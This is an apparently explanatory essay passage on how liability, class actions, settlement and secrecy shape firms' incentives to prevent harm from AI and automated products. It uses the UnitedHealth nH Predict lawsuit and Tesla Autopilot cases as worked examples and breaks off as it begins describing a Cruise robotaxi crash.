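American wrongful-death law mainly compensates the survivors. They can recover the income and services the dead person would have provided and, in most states, something for lost companionship. If a 45-year-old earned $60,000 a year, spent a quarter of it on personal needs and would have worked another twenty years, the economic loss is $900,000, before any discount for early payment. For a retired person with grown children, the economic loss may be close to nothing.

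Government agencies use a different number, the value of a statistical life, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *Cost of Injury in the United States* explains the idea with an old estimate of $2 million. If ten thousand people each spend $200 on safety and this prevents one death among them, together they have paid $2 million to save one life, without knowing whose. The figure doesn't mean any of them could pay $2 million to avoid dying. The US Department of Transportation has used a value of about $13 million in recent years.

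The two numbers differ because they measure different things. Damages are supposed to replace what the survivors have lost, and money can replace a salary. The value of a statistical life reflects what people will give up to reduce a small risk to their own lives, and they care about staying alive for reasons that have little to do with their salaries. The value of a statistical life is the better measure of L in the Hand formula for deciding how much a firm should spend on prevention.

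In the chatbot example, the firm will spend up to $200,000 to prevent an injury. If the injuries were deaths and society valued preventing each one at $13 million, the firm would bear about one and a half cents of every dollar of harm. Even if every family claimed, its $2 million payouts would cover only about 15 cents. Awarding each family $13 million would then make the firm bear the full harm, but that is far more than most people would choose to insure their lives for.

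### The nH Predict lawsuit

The dispute over nH Predict concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for the elderly. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth covered nursing-home care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until Lokken died a year later. Lokken's estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth Group and two subsidiaries, including naviHealth, which developed nH Predict.

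The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and knew that it had a 90% error rate. They base that figure on their belief that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They also allege that the company kept using the tool because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, this would be a clear case of a firm relying on a low claim rate.

Both numbers should be treated with caution. The plaintiffs took the 0.2% from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

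| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeed | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' allegation about UnitedHealth | about 0.2% | over 90% | about 2 |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | about 100 |

The second row covers all insurers and all kinds of care, so it doesn't give UnitedHealth's own rate. But it suggests that 0.2% may be far too low.

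The reversal rate also can't be read as an error rate for all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The denials that nobody appealed may therefore include a larger share of correct ones. If every reversal in the second row was right, between 10% and around 98% of all denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 88% that nobody appealed were wrong.

Even so, appeals give insurers little incentive to avoid wrongful denials. The plaintiffs say that officials who hear these appeals can only reinstate benefits. An insurer that loses then pays what it already owed, plus the cost of the appeal. If a tenth of wrongly denied patients win their benefits back, the insurer keeps the money it owed the other nine-tenths, unless a regulator or a court steps in.

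UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about the error rate and about the company's reasons for using the tool, nH Predict. A spokesperson for Optum, part of the same group, told the trade publication Becker's that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* repeats these remarks.

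No court has decided who is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, recounts that an earlier ruling dismissed several state-law claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The order expressly leaves open whether nH Predict makes those decisions. It also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding doesn't establish how many denials were wrong.

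The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what the tool was meant to achieve and on any savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. Those documents could show whether the company weighed the cost of wrongful denials.

The case has moved slowly since the plaintiffs first sued in November 2023. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class. Under that timetable, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Three of the patients have died since the plaintiffs amended their complaint in April 2024, and their estates have taken over the claims.

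### When payouts exceed the loss

A class action can make it worthwhile to sue over losses that nobody would sue over alone, because one set of lawyers can pursue thousands of them together. It can also change what counts as a loss. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the nH Predict plaintiffs argue that class members overpaid for their insurance, since they would have paid less had they known how the company reviewed claims. Under this theory, a member can have a claim without having appealed a denial. If a million people had each overpaid by $5 a month for five years, the overpayments would total $300 million.

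UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In August 2026 the plaintiffs objected that it had raised this defence too late. The company also says a class action would be inappropriate, and without one the overpayment theory would be worth little.

Some statutes set a fixed payment per violation, so victims don't have to prove a loss. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows $500 for each unlawful automated call, and American regulators confirmed in 2024 that its rules cover AI-generated voices. An AI sales agent that made 100,000 such calls could cost its operator $50 million. If each call caused $1 of annoyance, full payment would be 500 times the harm. A firm may therefore have a stronger financial reason to prevent nuisance calls, which are easy to count and prove, than to prevent far more serious injuries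 that are hard to trace.

Arbitration clauses can also backfire. The company often pays most of the fees in a consumer arbitration, so lawyers have learned to file thousands of cases at once. If 5,000 users each claimed $100 and each case cost the company $2,000 in fees, it would owe $10 million in fees over a dispute worth $500,000. Paying every claim in full would cost less, even if most were weak. OpenAI's 2024 terms reduce this risk by having arbitrators handle similar claims in batches of up to 50 when the same lawyers bring 25 or more within ninety days. The 5,000 cases would become 100, which would remove much of the pressure to settle.

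## Does settling out of court weaken the incentive to be careful?

Suppose a court would certainly award a victim $100,000, and a trial would cost the victim $60,000 and the firm $65,000. After a trial, the victim would keep $40,000 and the firm would lose $165,000, so both gain from any settlement between those amounts. The amount they agree on depends on how well each side bargains.

About 90% of lawsuits in American state courts and over 99% in federal courts end without a trial, according to Shavell (2026) in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*. Not all of these cases settle, since courts dismiss some and plaintiffs drop others, but the figures also leave out disputes that settle before anyone files a suit. The payout in the formula for expected liability is therefore usually a settlement rather than a court award.

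Polinsky and Rubinfeld argued in *The deterrent effects of settlements and trials* (1988) that settlement weakens deterrence. A firm settles only when that costs it less than a trial would, so once someone has sued, the option of settling can only reduce what the firm expects to pay. If the two sides in the example settle for $90,000, the firm pays 45% less than it would have lost in court, and it has less reason to prevent the next accident.

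Courts could offset this by awarding higher damages. If the award rose to $175,000, the range would run from $115,000 to $240,000, and a settlement at the same point in the range would cost the firm $165,000. Friedman and Wickelgren (2003), in *Chilling, Settlement, and the Accuracy of the Legal System*, note that Polinsky and Rubinfeld recognised this remedy themselves.

### Suits that only settlement makes worthwhile

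The 1988 argument rests on the assumption that the victim sues. Shavell adds the cost of finding a lawyer, gathering facts and getting legal advice, which the victim bears before any bargaining. Suppose this cost is $45,000. If the victim expects a $90,000 settlement, it is worth paying. If the law banned settlements, the victim would have to spend $45,000 to gain $40,000 at trial, and so would not sue. The firm would then pay nothing for the injury, so in this example only the possibility of settling gives it a reason to take care.

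In slides on the paper, Shavell lowers only the pretrial cost, to $20,000. The victim would then sue even if a trial were the only option, and Polinsky and Rubinfeld's result holds again.

| Victim's pretrial cost | Firm pays if settlement is possible | Firm pays if only trials are possible |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $90,000 | nothing, because nobody sues |
| $20,000 | $90,000 | $165,000 |

A real firm will have victims of both kinds. With these numbers, settlement lowers the firm's average cost per injury only if more than 55% of the victims would have sued without it. Injuries from AI products are often expensive to investigate, which would put more victims in the first row, where settlement strengthens deterrence.

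### How much care the firm takes

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)z, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and z is what an accident costs the firm. Cooter and Ulen's cost formula is the same, except that it uses the harm to the victim instead of z. The firm increases its spending until −p′(x)z = 1, the point where another dollar of care reduces its expected accident costs by only a dollar. If z is low enough, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, and the firm takes no care.

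What the firm pays depends on whether victims sue. Let h be the harm, which is also the court's award, and k the victim's pretrial cost. A trial costs the victim tV and the injurer tI, and s is the settlement. Shavell's first two propositions are:

- If the parties may settle, victims sue when h > tV and s > k. The first condition makes the threat of a trial credible, and the second makes it worth preparing the case. The firm then pays s, which lies between h − tV and h + tI.
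- If the law allows only trials, victims sue when h − tV > k, and the firm loses h + tI.

If these conditions fail, nobody sues and the firm takes no care. By a third proposition, allowing settlement never reduces the number of suits and may increase it. Settlement tends to lower care when h − tV > k, because victims would have sued without it. When k is at least h − tV but less than s, victims sue only because they might settle, so care can rise.

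Shavell illustrates this with p(x) = 0.5/(1 + 0.01x). An accident causes $100,000 of harm, a trial costs the victim $30,000 and the firm $40,000, and pretrial costs are $25,000. The two sides could settle for any amount from $70,000 to $140,000.

| | Firm pays per accident | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues | 0 | 0 | 50% | $50,000 |
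| Settlement | $90,000 | $2,021 | 2.4% | about $5,000 |
| Trial | $140,000 | $2,546 | 1.9% | about $6,200 |

The last column is the sum of care, expected harm and expected legal costs. Trials make the firm more careful than settlements do, but they cost society more here because each trial takes $70,000 in fees. Whether victims sue at all has a much larger effect than whether they settle.

That conclusion depends partly on the accident function, which Shavell chose for illustration. With his function, paying $90,000 per accident instead of $140,000 raises the chance of an accident by about a quarter. Karpathy's rule of thumb suggests that each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, costs the same. If so, the accident rate would be inversely proportional to what the firm pays per accident, and the same discount would raise the rate by 56%. Settlement may therefore weaken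 care more in AI than in Shavell's example.

Trials can also be better for society than settlements. In another of Shavell's examples, the victim would have to spend $99,915 on a trial to win $100,000, and the firm settles for $90. An accident is certain if the firm takes no care, and $90 is too little to make it take any, so society loses about $100,000. If the law allowed only trials, the victim would still sue for a small gain. The firm would then face a loss of $100,100, so it would spend about $3,064 on care and reduce the chance of an accident to about 3%. The numbers are extreme, but a firm with good lawyers and a victim who can barely afford a trial may settle near the bottom of the range.

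### What would the right settlement be?

Shavell's last two propositions compare the parties' decisions with those of a planner minimising the total cost to society. The planner would bring a suit only if its effect on care justified the legal expense, and would then always settle, since a settlement can deter as much as a trial without the trial costs. The ideal settlement is the harm plus the victim's pretrial costs, because society bears both when an accident ends in settlement. If that is more than the firm would lose at trial, the planner would settle for the most the firm would agree to pay.

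In the example with the table, the ideal settlement is $125,000. The firm would then spend $2,400 on care, and the chance of an accident would be 2%. The actual settlement of $90,000 is too low, even though settling is the right choice.

Victims sue if they expect the settlement to exceed their pretrial costs, whether or not the suit would make anyone safer. In one of Shavell's variations, a victim who would have to spend $50,000 to obtain $45,000 doesn't sue, and the chance of an accident remains 50%. The prospect of a $150,000 settlement, which the firm would have accepted rather than go to trial, would have reduced that chance to under 2%. In another variation, care does so little good that the firm wouldn't take any even if it had to pay for accidents, but victims still sue because the settlement covers their costs.

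Courts could try to improve on the parties' settlements, but Shavell thinks they would often struggle to judge whether a kind of lawsuit is worth having, because they would need to know how far firms can reduce the risk and how strongly firms would respond to claims. Checking the settlement amount would often be easier, as it requires only an estimate of the harm and the legal costs so far.

Shavell adds that trials develop the law and let the public see how courts reach their decisions, two benefits that the model leaves out. The parties have little reason to value either, so some cases that they would rather settle should probably go to trial. This argument is fairly strong for AI, because it is still unclear in American law whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and each case that settles before a ruling leaves the question open for longer.

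A trial might ruin an injured person, who may sue only because a settlement is likely. According to Shavell's slides, this is another way settlement can strengthen deterrence. But a victim who fears a trial will also accept less, so a large company that can treat the case as one of hundreds has a bargaining advantage.

### Settlement can make trials less accurate

Friedman and Wickelgren found a problem that higher damages do not solve. In their model, some firms cause harm and others only appear to. For example, two factories might emit different chemicals, only one of which causes cancer. Each firm knows whether it causes harm, but the victim does not.

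Dangerous firms are more willing to settle because they would do worse in court. When a firm rejects a victim's offer, the victim will therefore suspect that the firm is harmless and put less work into the trial. Friedman and Wickelgren assume that hard work helps most when there is real evidence to find, so the reduced effort mainly benefits dangerous firms and weakens the deterrent. Courts can restore it by raising damages, but harmless firms that are wrongly found liable then pay more too, and some of them abandon useful activities.

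A ban on settlement can therefore leave society better off even when policymakers set damages as well as they can. A ban is most likely to help when litigation is cheap and harmless firms are easily deterred. Litigation over AI is expensive, which weakens the case for a ban. Still, a company facing claims over suicides that its chatbot did not cause would be like the harmless factory, and higher damages would make its position worse.

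### What silence is worth

A firm that expects further claims has another reason to settle, because a settlement can keep the details secret. *Hush money* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1999) describes a chemical leak at a Xerox plant near Webster, New York, which the company told residents posed no long-term health risk. Two families later sued, alleging that the plant's discharges had caused illnesses including a rare cancer. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million and relocated them, without admitting liability. The judge sealed the records and barred the families and the lawyers from discussing the matter publicly.

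Daughety and Reinganum model a firm with one known victim and perhaps a second who blames bad luck. A trial would certainly alert the second victim, an open settlement might, and a confidential settlement is less likely to. Suppose the second victim's claim would cost the firm $2 million, and the chance of this person finding out is 50% after an open settlement and 10% after a confidential one. Confidentiality then saves the firm an expected $800,000, and the first victim can demand a share of that. With forty unaware victims instead of one, the expected saving would be $32 million.

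In Daughety and Reinganum's model, early victims always gain from being able to sell their silence, while later victims lose. Secrecy usually makes settlement more likely, and the average victim can be better off. Daughety and Reinganum therefore advise against a uniform rule on secrecy and would let judges decide. But their analysis leaves out continuing danger. If the product is still on sale, silence may lead to further injuries as well as unpaid claims.

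### Secrecy and the next version of the product

Daughety and Reinganum's *Secrecy and Safety* (2005) examines this danger in a two-period model. In the first period, a firm buys a technology without knowing how safe it is and sells the product to people who don't know either. Everyone who is hurt complains to the firm, which pays those with a viable case. Each victim knows only about their own injury, but the firm sees all the complaints and can work out how dangerous the product is.

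In the second period, the firm either keeps the technology or buys a new one of unknown safety. If it has committed to open settlements, buyers know its record. If it settles in secret, they see only its price and whether it kept the technology.

Secrecy reduces safety partly because victims who can't share evidence are less likely to have a viable case. Suppose a new technology injures 5% of buyers on average, each injury causes a loss of $1,000, and each settlement costs the two sides $500 between them. There are a million buyers, and switching to another new technology costs the firm $12 million. If victims can share evidence and 40% have viable cases, an injury costs the firm and the victim a combined $1,200 on average, and the firm replaces any technology that injures more than 6% of buyers. If secrecy cuts the share with viable cases to 10%, an injury costs $1,050 on average, and the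 threshold rises to about 6.14%.

The change is small because buyers in the model expect to bear some losses and so pay less for the product, which means the firm loses money even on harm it doesn't compensate. When only buyers are hurt, the firm makes the right decision about whether to keep or replace the technology under either policy. When bystanders are hurt, the price doesn't fall to reflect their losses, so the firm keeps too many dangerous technologies whether or not it settles openly.

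Suspicion among buyers also reduces safety. A firm with a safe product wants to charge more for it, but a firm with a dangerous one could charge the same price. Buyers therefore purchase less often at high prices, and the safest products lose the most sales. Daughety and Reinganum weight each unit sold by its safety, and find that secrecy lowers the average safety of what the firm sells even if it has no effect on lawsuits. Under other conditions, all the firms that keep their technology charge the same price, so buyers cannot use price to tell dangerous products from safer ones. Firms then keep even more of the technologies they should replace.

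However, lost sales also give the firm a reason to prefer openness. If secrecy doesn't reduce the number of viable cases, the firm would pay for an independent auditor to confirm that it settles openly. The more claims secrecy suppresses, the less the firm will pay for the audit, and beyond some point it may prefer secrecy even if the audit is free. Daughety and Reinganum cite General Electric, which once hired an accounting firm to prove that General Electric was keeping a promise about prices. They know of few, if any, firms that have made a similar commitment about product liability settlements.

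Defenders of confidential settlements say that shared evidence encourages nuisance suits, that firms have trade secrets to protect, and that many cases would not settle without confidentiality. Families may also want privacy, especially if the evidence includes months of a dead relative's conversations with a chatbot. Critics say that secret settlements concealed defects in products including breast implants, pickup trucks and heart valves. Daughety and Reinganum, in their 1999 paper, mention the legal scholar Arthur Miller's reply that in many of these cases secrecy did not cause further harm.

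### Do AI companies resemble the firms in these models?

A chatbot company can know more than the firm in the 2005 model because it may have logs of conversations as well as complaints. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2026 analysis of *SB 1119*, a bill on children's safety, notes that an earlier California law already requires chatbot platforms to have procedures for detecting and responding to users' talk of suicide or self-harm. However, a log doesn't show what the user did next. Daughety and Reinganum assume every victim complains, but many people harmed by a chatbot probably never do. The company may therefore know much more about how often its chatbot makes errors than about how often it harms people.

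Whatever a settlement forbids, a journalist can still ask a public chatbot the same dangerous question and publish the answer. But outsiders will find it much harder to reproduce a failure that appears only after weeks of private conversation, or to learn which fixes the company considered and rejected. That evidence usually emerges through lawsuits, and a confidential settlement can keep it from other victims.

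In the 1999 model, the second victim learns only that the firm may be at fault and has to prove a separate case. Chatbot users, by contrast, share the same AI system, so a document showing that the company knew of a flaw could help thousands of claimants. Silence should therefore be worth more to an AI company than to Xerox, whose neighbours had different illnesses.

The assumption about prices fits chatbots worst. Many people use them for free, and few paying users are likely to subtract the expected cost of injury from what they will pay for a subscription. Suppose the buyers in the earlier example ignored the risk, and each viable case cost the firm $1,250, including its own costs. The firm would then consider only what these cases cost it, an average of $500 per injury under openness and $125 under secrecy. It would keep a technology that injured up to 7.4% of users under openness, and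 up to 14.6% under secrecy. In the earlier example, where buyers allowed for the risk, secrecy moved the threshold by only 0.14 percentage points.

An AI company replaces its models often, for reasons unrelated to injuries. A dangerous model may be gone within a year, and complaints about it are less useful for judging its successor. But some hazards come from design choices that a company can carry over from one model to the next, such as encouraging long emotional conversations.

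SB 1119 would require operators of companion chatbots to undergo annual independent audits, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Parents could learn from a child safety audit some of what secret settlements conceal, though not how much a company had paid to settle.

Shavell's model also fits AI poorly because it assumes that the victim would certainly win at trial. A victim who has a 50% chance of winning $100,000 but would have to spend $60,000 on a trial has no credible threat to sue, and so gets no settlement. Many people whose injuries from a chatbot are hard to prove may be in this position, and whether settlement weakens deterrence is irrelevant to their cases.

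The parties in Shavell's model also ignore the effect of their case on later ones, but Shavell notes that a firm facing a stream of product liability claims might take it into account. Such a firm may pay more than the usual maximum to avoid a damaging precedent, or refuse to settle weak claims to discourage others. AI companies are probably in this position, since another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes "a wave of lawsuits" from bereaved families. Complaints filed in court are normally public, so when Tesla settles a crash case confidentially, or Character.AI settles with a family, other victims can still learn that someone sued, but they are less likely to learn what the evidence showed or how much the company paid.

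### Laws against secret settlements

Some American states restrict secret settlements that conceal a danger to the public. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 (Florida Senate, *Miscellaneous Procedural Matters*, 2024) forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard" or information that could help people protect themselves from one. It also voids any part of a private agreement that does so. The Act defines a public hazard as anything that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", including a product, a procedure or a person. This definition seems to cover a chatbot whether it counts as a product or a service.

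Anyone substantially affected can challenge such an order or agreement, and so can the news media. A judge examines disputed material in private and releases only what the public needs in order to understand the hazard. Trade secrets unrelated to the hazard stay protected.

Florida courts have read the law to cover physical danger but not financial loss, according to the Florida Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011). The law might therefore cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, but it would not cover one that gave ruinous tax advice. The review found that lawyers seldom invoked the law, mostly in product cases, and that it was rarely used against private settlements. One likely reason is that newspapers can't challenge settlements they don't know about. A court may also have to form some view on whether the product causes injury, which is often the question the settlement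 avoided.

The Washington State Legislature's *Product liability/hazardous substance claims* sets a different test, allowing courts to enforce confidentiality terms about an alleged product hazard only if they find that the terms serve the public interest. The judge weighs the public's right to understand the risk against the protection of trade secrets and other commercial information. The claimant only has to allege that the hazard threatens other people, so a court can apply the test without first deciding what caused the injury. But the law covers products and hazardous substances, so an AI company could argue that its chatbot is a service the law doesn't cover.

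Both laws mainly remove a firm's power to enforce a victim's silence. This should reduce what the firm will pay for that silence, so the laws protect later victims partly at the expense of the first. A victim who has settled and wants to be left alone can still stay silent, and neither law expressly requires a private firm to publish what it paid.

By 2011, according to the Florida review, Virginia and Arkansas had also passed legislation in this area and Texas had adopted a court rule. California, where OpenAI and Character.AI are based, was not on the list. Members of Congress had repeatedly introduced a federal version since 1990, but none had passed. Laws that bind only courts don't stop the parties from dropping the lawsuit and putting the promise of silence in a private contract.

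New York legislators have proposed a similar law in every session since 2019. The New York State Assembly's *Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2025) would cover both court judgments and private agreements. FastDemocracy's page on the Senate version, *S 9765* (2026), shows a committee report on 5 May 2026 but no vote by either chamber. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected in *S.2995 (DeFrancisco) / A.7017-A (Weinstein)* that an earlier version defined "public hazard" so broadly that it covered virtually any claim for injury or property damage. The same objection applies to the 2025 text, which covers any condition of a product that has caused injury or creates a risk of it. A flaw that had caused one injury would therefore count even if the firm had since removed it.

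## What happened when makers of automated cars settled, fought or withdrew?

The plaintiffs in the best-known lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot refused to settle in secret, so the public knows both an amount for which Tesla could have settled and the amount a jury later ordered it to pay. Autopilot is driver-assistance software that steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

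On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee settled with the plaintiffs, which left Tesla as the only defendant at trial.

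### The $60 million proposal

On 30 May 2025 the plaintiffs proposed to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused (Scarcella, *Tesla rejected $60 million settlement before losing $243 million Autopilot verdict*). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told The Verge that Tesla countered with a fraction of that sum and required confidentiality, which his clients did not want. His firm, Singleton Schreiber, quotes him as saying that Tesla's offer was still "a very large sum of money". Neither side has published the amount of that offer.

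On 1 August the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million, $183 million more than the proposal (Electrek, 2025).

Whether Tesla was right to refuse the $60 million settlement depends mainly on how likely punitive damages seemed beforehand, and nobody outside the company knows what its lawyers thought. If Tesla had known that a loss would cost $243 million, refusing would have saved it money on average only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%, because $60 million is about a quarter of $243 million. Without the punitive damages, a loss would have cost $42.6 million plus legal fees, so Tesla would have done better by refusing even if it had been certain to lose.

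Tesla had some reason to be confident. In 2023 it won the first trial over a death that plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot, according to Fortune (2023), and another Autopilot case in California. A public settlement of $60 million would also have given later plaintiffs a figure to ask for, which may be why Tesla wanted confidentiality.

### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's request for a new trial or a smaller award on 19 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla filed a notice of appeal on 16 March. Tesla (2026) told investors in its first-quarter report that the facts and the law did not justify the damages, and that it had recorded an "immaterial accrual" for the case. American companies must set money aside when a loss is probable and they can estimate it, so Tesla apparently expects to pay far less than $243 million. The full sum would be about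 one day's revenue in that quarter, or half of the quarter's profit.

Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the plaintiffs' losses, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million, still nearly three times the plaintiffs' proposal. The Chamber's case page lists the appeal as pending.

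According to the same Electrek article, the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. Many victims could not pay for such an investigation. Benavides's family and Angulo also benefited from never having agreed to Tesla's terms. In a separate class action over how Tesla marketed its driver-assistance systems, a court sent four of the five original plaintiffs, all Tesla customers, to arbitration.

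### The confidential settlements

Tesla has settled most of the other prominent cases over deaths:

| Crash | How Tesla's part in the case ended | What Tesla paid |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2019 (Molander case) | Tesla won at trial, 2023 | Nothing in damages |
| California, 2018 (Walter Huang) | Settlement, April 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Florida, 2019 (Jeremy Banner) | Settlement, July 2025 | Undisclosed |
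| Florida, April 2019 (Naibel Benavides Leon) | Tesla lost at trial, August 2025; appeal pending | $243 million if the verdict stands |
| California, August 2019 (Jovani Maldonado, aged 15) | Settlement, September 2025 | Undisclosed |
| California, December 2019 (two people in a Honda) | Settlement, September 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Arizona, November 2023 (Johna Story) | Settlement, June 2026 | Undisclosed |
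| California, February 2023 (Genesis Mendoza) | Settlement, September 2026 | Undisclosed |

Carrier Management reported that the two settlements of September 2025 came weeks after the Florida verdict and a month before the trials were due to start. One case involved a Model S that ran a red light in Gardena. The plaintiffs in that case settled only with Tesla and kept their claims against the driver.

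In the Mendoza case, a Model S hit a fire truck parked across a motorway with its emergency lights flashing. The judge let the family argue that Tesla misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and called the name "plausibly misleading". According to Carscoops, Tesla then settled less than two months before a trial set for 26 October, so no jury will decide whether the name misled Mendoza.

Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* calls Tesla's settlements a rational strategy but also an admission, and says that Tesla lost badly the one time it did not settle. The Molander trial contradicts the claim about losing. Settling is not necessarily an admission either, because a company that expects to win may still settle to avoid the cost of a trial and a small chance of an enormous award. Tesla was also settling before the Florida verdict. It settled with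 Huang's family the day before trial in 2024, as the Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024) reported, and with Banner's family shortly before the Florida trial began. The verdict probably made later settlements more expensive, but this can't be checked because the sums are undisclosed.

### What changed in the cars

A Tesla Model Y running Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit and killed Johna Story, aged 71, at high speed on an Arizona highway. She had got out of a car to direct traffic around a collision caused by sun glare. FSD is more capable than Tesla's Autopilot but still needs a driver to supervise it. Story's was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

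In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, began investigating whether FSD copes with glare, fog, dust and other conditions that limit what its cameras can see. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then it knew of nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis examines whether FSD detects that its vision has deteriorated and warns the driver in time to react (NHTSA, 2026).

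In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system detected the poor visibility only immediately before impact, or not at all. Tesla had developed a software update for the problem, but NHTSA thought the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling might have led it to under-report such crashes. In April 2026, Tesla executives said on an earnings call that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the issues. NHTSA was still asking for information in July, in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

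Tesla has changed Autopilot too. In 2021 it began using a camera inside newer cars to check whether drivers were watching the road. In December 2023, after an earlier NHTSA investigation, it recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that strengthened warnings to inattentive drivers. In February 2026 it stopped using the Autopilot name in California, where the state was about to suspend its sales licence for 30 days over misleading marketing. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that this satisfied the state. The lawsuits may also have influenced the decision, since Tesla was still defending the Mendoza family's claims about the name, but the threat to sales was more immediate.

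### Did Tesla pay instead of fixing?

Tesla both settled claims and changed its product. It reported the new cameras about two months before news of the settlement with Story's daughter. Settlements concern past crashes, so a company that had fixed every known fault would still have old claims to settle. The crashes in the table happened between 2018 and 2023, and some involved much older cars, such as Mendoza's 2014 Model S. American rules of evidence make it easier to settle old claims while fixing the product, since plaintiffs in federal court generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the earlier design was defective.

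It is harder to say whether Tesla fixed as much as it should have. The plaintiffs in the Florida case said that the 2019 Model S needed software to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019, and that braking for more obstacles would have caused more false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. If so, the benefit of the extra braking is the number of crashes it prevents minus the number it causes. The objection about false alarms and collisions doesn't apply to the first two features, and restricting where drivers can use Autopilot mostly takes software, which costs about the same for one car as for a million.

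Unlike the cost of a software fix, the cost of new hardware rises with the number of cars. Spread over the 3.2 million cars in the FSD investigation, a $243 million verdict is $76 per car, and a $60 million settlement is $19. If a better camera cost $100 per car to fit, replacing them all would cost $320 million. The US Department of Transportation has valued a life at $13 million, so, ignoring injuries, the replacement would have to prevent about 25 deaths to be worthwhile. NHTSA knew of one death. On that count alone, a planner who cared about every victim might also decline to replace every camera, and would look first for a software fix or the cars with the worst cameras. But the count may be too low, and it covers only crashes that have already happened.

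Tesla has not said how many cameras it changed, what they cost or how many crashes it expects them to prevent. Outsiders can't easily work out these numbers because, according to Electrek, Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of the crash reports it files with NHTSA, while General Motors, Ford and Toyota redact almost none. The record is therefore equally consistent with a company that fixes whatever is worth fixing and settles the rest, and with one that delays good fixes because most crashes cost it little.

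### Cruise and the cost of losing a permit

The settlement with an injured pedestrian was a small part of what a crash cost Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet.

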